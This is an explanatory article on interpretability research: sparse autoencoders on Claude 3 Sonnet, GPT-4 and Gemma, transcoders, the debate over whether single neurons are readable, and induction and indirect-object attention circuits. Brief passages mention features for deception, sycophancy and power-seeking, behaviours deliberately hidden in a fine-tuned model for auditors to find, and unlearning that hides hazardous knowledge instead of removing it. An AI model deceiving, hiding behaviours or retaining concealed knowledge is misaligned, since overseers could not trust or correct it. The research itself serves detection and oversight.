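A language model can achieve a lower loss with a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

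The researchers then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of these features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Even the neuron whose activity matched the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

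To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Features also did better in an automated test. Given a feature's description, Claude was right 74% of the time about which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

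Two controls tested whether the SAE had merely found patterns in the text. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model, most of the features they could interpret responded to just one token. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its SAE features resembled those of the first. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

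Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". This prediction was optimistic given that the result was about one layer, but researchers could test it.

### Feature splitting

The number of features chosen for a dictionary affects what those features are. With 512 features, the SAE had one for base64, a format for writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features it had three for base64, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

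The three base64 features captured real differences. One responded mainly to letters and another to single digits. The second also made non-digits more likely as the next token. This matches the tokenizer, which merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for and recognised only after decoding the passages.

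Features do not always split neatly as the dictionary grows, and some merge with parts of others. One large dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one or two directions. If so, dictionary size works like image resolution, and researchers don't need to find one correct number of features. But they also can't tell how many features the model has by counting those in a dictionary.

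### Claude 3 Sonnet

The first detailed results from a production model came seven months later. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic then offered to users. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is also smaller than an MLP layer, so training an SAE on it takes less compute.

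The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and these active features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

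The researchers used scaling laws to plan these runs. They trained many smaller SAEs and found that the loss fell roughly as a power of the compute used. The best numbers of features and training steps also grew as powers of compute, and the number of features grew slightly faster. The researchers could therefore choose settings for the large runs without trial and error at that scale.

Many features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, such as division by zero or a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence.

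Steering usually changed the model's behaviour in line with the feature's label. When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error feature made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting the same feature to a strongly negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the output the corrected code would have produced. When the researchers raised a feature for addition, the model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explained that the function added its inputs.

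These values are far outside the normal range, so such tests show what a feature can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Ablation is a better test of a feature's normal role. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn. The features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

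The same example shows that reading a model's thoughts from its most active features can mislead. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features scored better on interpretability than randomly chosen neurons.

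Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. A dictionary with $N$ working features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in every $N$ tokens. By that rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take around a billion working features. However, a model could represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

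The features included some for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues stress that a model needs some representation of lying just to understand text about it, and that they had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety.

The strongest conclusion these experiments support is that a production model contains many directions that people can describe and that affect its output as described. This is a substantial result, since in 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. But it does not establish superposition, because the researchers chose the size of the dictionary themselves.

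### GPT-4 and the open models

About two weeks after the Sonnet results, OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its features were dead, compared with up to 90% in their tests without countermeasures. They reduced the share by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and by adding a term to the loss that trains dead features on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

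Larger dictionaries did better on most measures. One test measured how well the single best feature could perform each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text. The scores improved as the SAE trained, even though its training didn't use the labels. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries for equally accurate reconstructions, and the reconstructions still had significant errors. When they replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

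Outsiders can also study open-weight models. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer, with up to about 260,000 features each, and separate versions for the chat models. Four selected layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with about a million features. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

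By then the team's interests had shifted. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using existing ones, for instance to study jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still presents Gemma Scope 2, and the SAEs for Gemma 4 that Neuronpedia has hosted since May 2026 came from another group, Decode Research.

Other groups have extended the method to newer kinds of model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including some with mixture-of-experts layers. Training SAEs no longer always takes a large company's resources. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on 14 GPUs for three places in each Qwen3 layer. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes a dictionary of about a million features trained on a mixture-of-experts model with a 2,048-dimensional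 residual stream, or 512 features per dimension. At layer 4, the dictionary left 12.6% of the variance unexplained.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE can show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but it does not show how the layer turned one set into the other. A transcoder is meant to fill that gap. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

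$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y\big(f(x)\big)\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on the input of a later one is linear, so they can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed. That calculation is much harder when the signal passes through the original neurons.

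Transcoder results varied. In the first *Gemma Scope* (2024), transcoders damaged a Gemma 2 model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP's output did at the same sparsity. The researchers listed several possible reasons, including that transcoders work less well with gated neurons.

Part of the trouble may be that an MLP layer behaves partly like a linear map, and an ordinary transcoder has to use features to imitate it. Nora Belrose proposed the skip transcoder, which appears in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). It adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to handle the linear part, so the features only have to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without this term, and those with it reconstructed the MLP's output better at the same sparsity.

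SAEs and transcoders normally cover one layer at a time. But the residual stream carries information forward, so a feature that appears in layer 10 may still be there in layer 20, and separate SAEs would list it again at every layer. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers together, so it can represent such a feature once. In the version that McDougall and colleagues released, each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones, so the reconstruction of a layer never uses information from later layers. A crosscoder can also cover two different models at once, which lets researchers look for shared features.

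A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each feature reads the input of one MLP layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This can replace a long chain of near-identical features with a single step, which makes attribution graphs smaller. McDougall and colleagues found that on Gemma 3, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on an output. Cross-layer transcoders are larger, however, because each layer needs a decoder for itself and for every later layer. A model with 20 layers needs 210 decoders, compared with 20 for ordinary transcoders. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

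Because a transcoder has the same input and output as the MLP it replaces, researchers can compare its features directly with the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this with transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

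## The case that individual neurons are already readable

If many transcoder features are copies of neurons, it is fair to ask why anyone should train a dictionary. Cammarata raised this question in October 2026, in a 26,000-word essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He had helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, but early evidence for superposition convinced him, like much of the field, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. This was the usual view by 2023, when Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

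Cammarata describes superposition as a second learning principle. The first is that a network with enough neurons groups related things together. When it runs out of neurons, it starts to combine unrelated things, only because they don't interfere with each other. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from what such a neuron responds to. Cammarata thinks the first principle explains nearly everything, including most neurons that look mixed. If he is right, researchers can study the network directly, without the errors that a dictionary introduces.

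### The car and dog circuit

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in it that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they presented this circuit in *Zoom In* (2020) as an example of superposition. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. In principle, if a dog activates a few of these neurons strongly and a car activates many of them weakly, a later neuron can tell the two apart with the right weighted sum.

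This reading is correct only if some later neuron computes that sum. Cammarata now reports that none does, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He and Olah showed no other circuit of this kind, and he has never seen another and knows of none in print.

He also has a simpler explanation for the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which is that it detected a V shape they share. This account comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

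These corrections remove evidence for superposition but don't provide evidence against it. The lack of a second circuit is also weak evidence, because much of the field had moved on to dictionaries and few people were looking for one. The positive case depends on models that Cammarata trained himself.

### Image models with more and less room

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even less coherent. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help deep layers learn. He finds that with these changes, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a model of the same size trained on the same data.

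This is probably his best evidence, because he kept the network size and the data fixed. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a network with equally few neurons and the same images should have shown just as much of it. A defender of superposition could reply that the old design wasted capacity in its deep layers, so the shortage was worse than you would expect from the number of neurons.

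Cammarata also varied the size of the improved network over a 300-fold range. Neurons in smaller networks covered coarser concepts, rather than combining more unrelated things as they should have if superposition were the explanation. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. According to Africa's (2026) summary of the essay, in *David Africa's Shortform*, neurons also seemed to stay interpretable when Cammarata reduced layers to very few neurons.

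The original toy models could not have behaved like this because their features were unrelated, so there was no coarser concept for a small network to learn. The word networks that Prieto and colleagues trained are a closer comparison because related words shared directions in them, but they still represented far more words than they had dimensions.

The results for images may not carry over to language. An image classifier of this kind distinguishes about a thousand categories, while a language model has to handle a huge number of names and facts. Most of these are rare, and rare features are the ones the theory predicts will be in superposition.

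### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to new patterns related to its existing ones during training, and those lead to further patterns in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things, but each step in its development makes sense.

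The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a paper he worked on before he had watched neurons grow over training. He now reports the same pattern everywhere he has looked. He even retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and tracked the least readable neurons he could find. They had expanded to respond to closely related concepts, in ways that made sense.

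Under recursive generalisation, a researcher who knows one of a neuron's meanings can look for the others among related topics, whereas under superposition the pairing of "iy" with some other topic would be close to an accident. However, people are good at finding a link between almost any two things once they know to look for one. Watching the neuron during training helps to test whether a link is real, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. A blind comparison with randomly paired topics would be even more convincing.

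### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons scored very poorly for interpretability in two projects from 2023. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, gave very different results. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Results for mixture-of-experts models were roughly similar.

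Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact numbers, and he kept a headline figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. The numbers change with the depth of the layer, with what counts as one thing (for example, closely related idioms in two languages), and with how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The audit tool also gave this neuron some "unrelated jobs", but these often turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In the sets he has studied more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but these samples were small.

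The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in method as well as differences between models. Bricken and colleagues included weak activations, and leaving them out makes neurons look more monosemantic. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron that responds to one topic when positive and another when negative is polysemantic as a whole but has two monosemantic poles.

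### Cutting the weak activations

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They named three ways neurons could be unworkable units. The meaningful units might be directions or groups of neurons. The inputs that strongly activate a neuron might be too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

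They first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, this would add 0.058 nats, and the model would assign the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

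The test removed no neurons from the shared expert, so the 92.2% excludes it. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, which implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, because the model then needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

Sparse activity leaves fewer activations to explain. A description that covers only a neuron's strong activations can still account for most of what the neuron contributes. But sparse activity alone is not evidence against superposition, which needs sparse features, and Bricken and colleagues showed that neurons in sparsely active models can still be unreadable.

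inneratom-ai has another concern, which is that the router may make neurons in experts look more selective than they are. The strongest activations of such neurons fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens that each expert receives. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not apply there.

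### Grouping a neuron's activations into modes

The second step deals with neurons that respond to several kinds of text. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept, so they sort its activations mainly by how the network uses them.

In one approach, researchers trace which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later neurons used the result. They call this small diagram of causes and effects a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron. Two passages on different topics can belong to the same mode, but only if they involve the same parts of the network in the same way.

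Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, and the others had only a few important modes. One neuron, for instance, responds to "Colorado" and, rarely, to "tornado", possibly because both words end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues also examine how the rest of the model distinguishes between such a neuron's meanings.

This approach is reasonable, but it replaces the claim critics originally doubted with one that is easier to satisfy. A neuron can have a single mode and still respond to inputs that no person would group together. Modes show that the network uses the neuron consistently, but whether people can understand the neuron depends on the descriptions.

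### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each neuron. They tested the descriptions in three main ways.

In the detection test, another model uses a description of a neuron to judge whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because a model can separate passages about Colorado from random ones without information about whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The 95% figure would also be less informative for a rare feature. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the model is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, the model would flag the right passage and about 50 others in every thousand.

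In the simulation test, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers then ablate the neuron, which does some damage, and measure how much of that damage the predicted activations repair when they replace the real ones. For strong activations, simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablation does 10 units of damage and at most 8 can be repaired, 73% means about 5.8 units. This test is stricter than detection because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use.

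In the input synthesis test, a model writes new text meant to activate a neuron, using only the neuron's description. These passages activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only matched the topic of the known examples would be unlikely to do this, so the agents had probably found something close to what activates the neuron. But the test can't show whether inputs missing from the description also activate it.

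Together, the tests provide good evidence that strong activations are readable, but little evidence about weak ones. Tigges and colleagues observe that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe it. Their sparsity figures come from only one model, and inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token to stay within the same rise in loss.

### Circuits made of neurons

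A neuron-level explanation would be useless if every behaviour involved tens of thousands of neurons, even if each neuron had a clear meaning. In November 2025, a year before the Goodfire paper, Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. They used this finding to trace circuits directly among neurons on a variety of tasks.

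They rely on gradient-based attribution. In its simplest form, the method estimates the effect of neuron $i$ on an output $y$, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words, as

$$\text{effect}_i \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every neuron at once, while ablation needs a separate run for each. The estimate is exact only if the output depends linearly on the activation, so researchers still have to check the resulting circuit by intervening on it.

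A good circuit is sparse, meaning it has few parts, and faithful, meaning those parts account for the model's behaviour on the task. inneratom-ai credits the Transluce work with showing that circuits of neurons can be both. In practice, this means researchers no longer need to train transcoders before tracing a circuit, as the LessWrong user J Bostock noted in reply to Africa. But a small circuit can still be hard to read, so this result supports the case for neurons only alongside evidence about what the neurons mean.

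### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons concern what makes them fire. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap instead studied what a neuron's output vector contributes to the model's output, using a method for interpreting such vectors called the J-lens. They revisited three common objections to neurons, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The first objection is that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. In the sampled cases, though, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Earlier methods made neurons look less readable, as shown by one that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. An existing automated description of its inputs didn't mention "John" at all. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and anyone who read the vector with a positive sign would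 have got its effect backwards.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than the 90% in Cammarata's audit. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative passes this test because it never adds both at once. Knowing what a neuron writes also doesn't explain why it fired. An auditor who sees only that the "John" neuron is active can't tell whether a conversation is about hacking or the Bible.

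The second objection is that each layer represents concepts in its own way, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The third is that facts are spread over many neurons, and they agree in part. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The model seems to recall a fact through several readable paths. This is encouraging for understanding how the model knows a fact, but less so for deleting the fact by removing a few neurons.

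In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on safety tasks in open-weight models. They or a Claude agent chose the neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, without training on labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in it. Most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how.

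The weaker detection scores are unsurprising, since a classifier learns from labels and can combine information from a whole layer. But they mean that a readable neuron may be an incomplete detector of the concept it is named after.

### Praise, objections and replies

Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, praised Cammarata's essay on the internals of neural networks, and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

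Several researchers were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. He made the first criticism before the November paper supplied many of the measurements that the essay lacked. The second still applies to the extent that the hard problem is explaining how thousands of neurons produce a behaviour together.

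Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Much of the disagreement is about what "readable" means. A neuron with a recognisable main topic is readable in one sense, but an auditor needs a description that also covers the exceptions. The results for weak activations suggest that short descriptions often don't.

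Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. A person could have a correct label for nearly every neuron and still not know how the model writes a program or comes to refuse a request. A set of 4,096 neurons contains more than eight million pairs, not counting larger groups.

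Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it remained an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His claim is about neurons, so it could be right even if, as Linsefors argues, something like superposition occurs in the residual stream.

A further objection is that a description that passes tests on an ordinary corpus might fail on the unusual prompts where a hidden behaviour would appear. testingthewaters recalls that one of the original reasons for this research was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

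Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that models are easy to interpret. OpenAI has also held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during them, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. His praise was therefore not fully independent. The findings from Transluce and from Shone and Dunlap carry extra weight because they come from outside Goodfire, though neither tested the 90% figure. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

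## The case that attention heads specialise

Attention heads are easier to study one at a time than neurons, partly because there are far fewer of them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for experiments, has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads. Researchers can also see directly which earlier tokens a head attends to, and in the clearest cases they can say what it copies from those tokens and what the model gets wrong without the head.

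### An induction circuit, token by token

If a model reads "fox lamp river fox" and the pattern repeats, the next word is "lamp", which an induction head would copy. A single head can't easily do this. At the second "fox" it could match the first "fox", but copying from there would only produce "fox" again. It needs to copy from the position after the first "fox", which initially holds no information about the word before it.

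A previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer work together. The previous-token head's QK circuit makes each position attend to the one just before it, and its OV circuit copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The induction head then compares the current token with what the previous-token head added at each position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
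|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | fox | lamp | river | fox |
| Information from the previous-token head | none | follows "fox" | follows "lamp" | follows "river" |
| Match with the current token, "fox" | no | yes | no | no |
| Induction head's attention from position 4 | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Write $e_j$ for the vector of the token at position $j$, and number the two heads 1 and 2. After the first head has run, the residual stream at position $j$ contains $e_j + W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}e_{j-1}$. The part of the second head's attention score that matters is then

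$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx e_i^{\top}\;\underbrace{W_Q^{(2)\top}W_K^{(2)}}_{\text{QK circuit of head 2}}\;\underbrace{W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}}_{\text{OV circuit of head 1}}\;e_{j-1}.$$

In a working induction circuit, this score is high when the token at position $i$ matches the one at position $j-1$, and low otherwise. The percentages in the table assume a score of 5 for a match and 0 for everything else. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a score of 5 would put only 13% of the attention on "lamp", and the score would have to be about 10 to reach 96%.

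The second head's OV circuit does the copying. It multiplies the vector for "lamp" by $W_O^{(2)}W_V^{(2)}$ and adds the result at position 4, which raises the score of "lamp" as the next token. So the head uses two pieces of information from position 2, the preceding word (from the key) and the word at that position (from the value).

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text. Researchers can also check it against the weights: both the matching and the copying should relate each token to itself, giving the matrices involved mostly positive eigenvalues. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that all the induction heads in the small attention-only models they had studied earlier passed both checks.

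Two attention heads compose when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote. The induction circuit is an example of K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the query, which changes what the current position matches. In V-composition, it enters the value, so information can travel from one token to a second, then to a third. All three need at least two attention layers, so an ordinary one-layer model can't form an induction circuit.

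Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, based on Q-composition. An earlier head finds the first "fox" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. The name "induction head" therefore describes what a head does, and researchers have to establish its mechanism separately.

### How induction heads form

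Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. To identify induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raised that token's score (copying).

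"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention only. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic was using it for several other projects.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, early in training. The improvement came somewhat earlier in the small models. The measure of in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, at which a model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Several heads' prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning improved little.

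Individual predictions also changed in ways that induction heads would cause. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

But matching dates don't prove that one change caused the other. Models might learn at this point to compose heads in many ways, with induction as only one of them. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous position's key:

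$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change gives a head the shifted key it needs without relying on an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump and two-layer models showed it sooner, as the hypothesis predicted.

Ablation provided the strongest evidence. When the researchers removed heads from small attention-only models after training, they found that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, medium causal evidence for small models with MLPs, and medium correlational evidence for large models.

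MLPs weaken the evidence because they can combine the outputs of several heads. In a model without MLPs, in-context learning is essentially the sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head gives a fairly direct measure of its share. The researchers also had less precise timing for the large models, for which they had about 15 training snapshots, compared with 200 for each small model.

The evidence for the largest model consists of examples. Some heads that passed the test on random tokens also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared again in another language. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with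 the 25% expected from an even spread. These examples make it plausible that induction heads matter in large models, but they don't show how much.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain part of how induction heads form in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task, proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it.

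### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction is a very general behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find all the heads behind a narrow one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average difference between the two names' scores was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

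The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets every later part of the model respond, so it mixes the head's direct effects with those that pass through other heads. Path patching isolates one connection, from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
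2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Recompute the MLPs.
3. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original sentence once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the score difference between the names falls, the connection was helping the model. With the final output as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) stood out, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' OV circuits to the vectors of many names. The original name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

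They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found the heads that affected those, and continued backwards in the same way. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they attend in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
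| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
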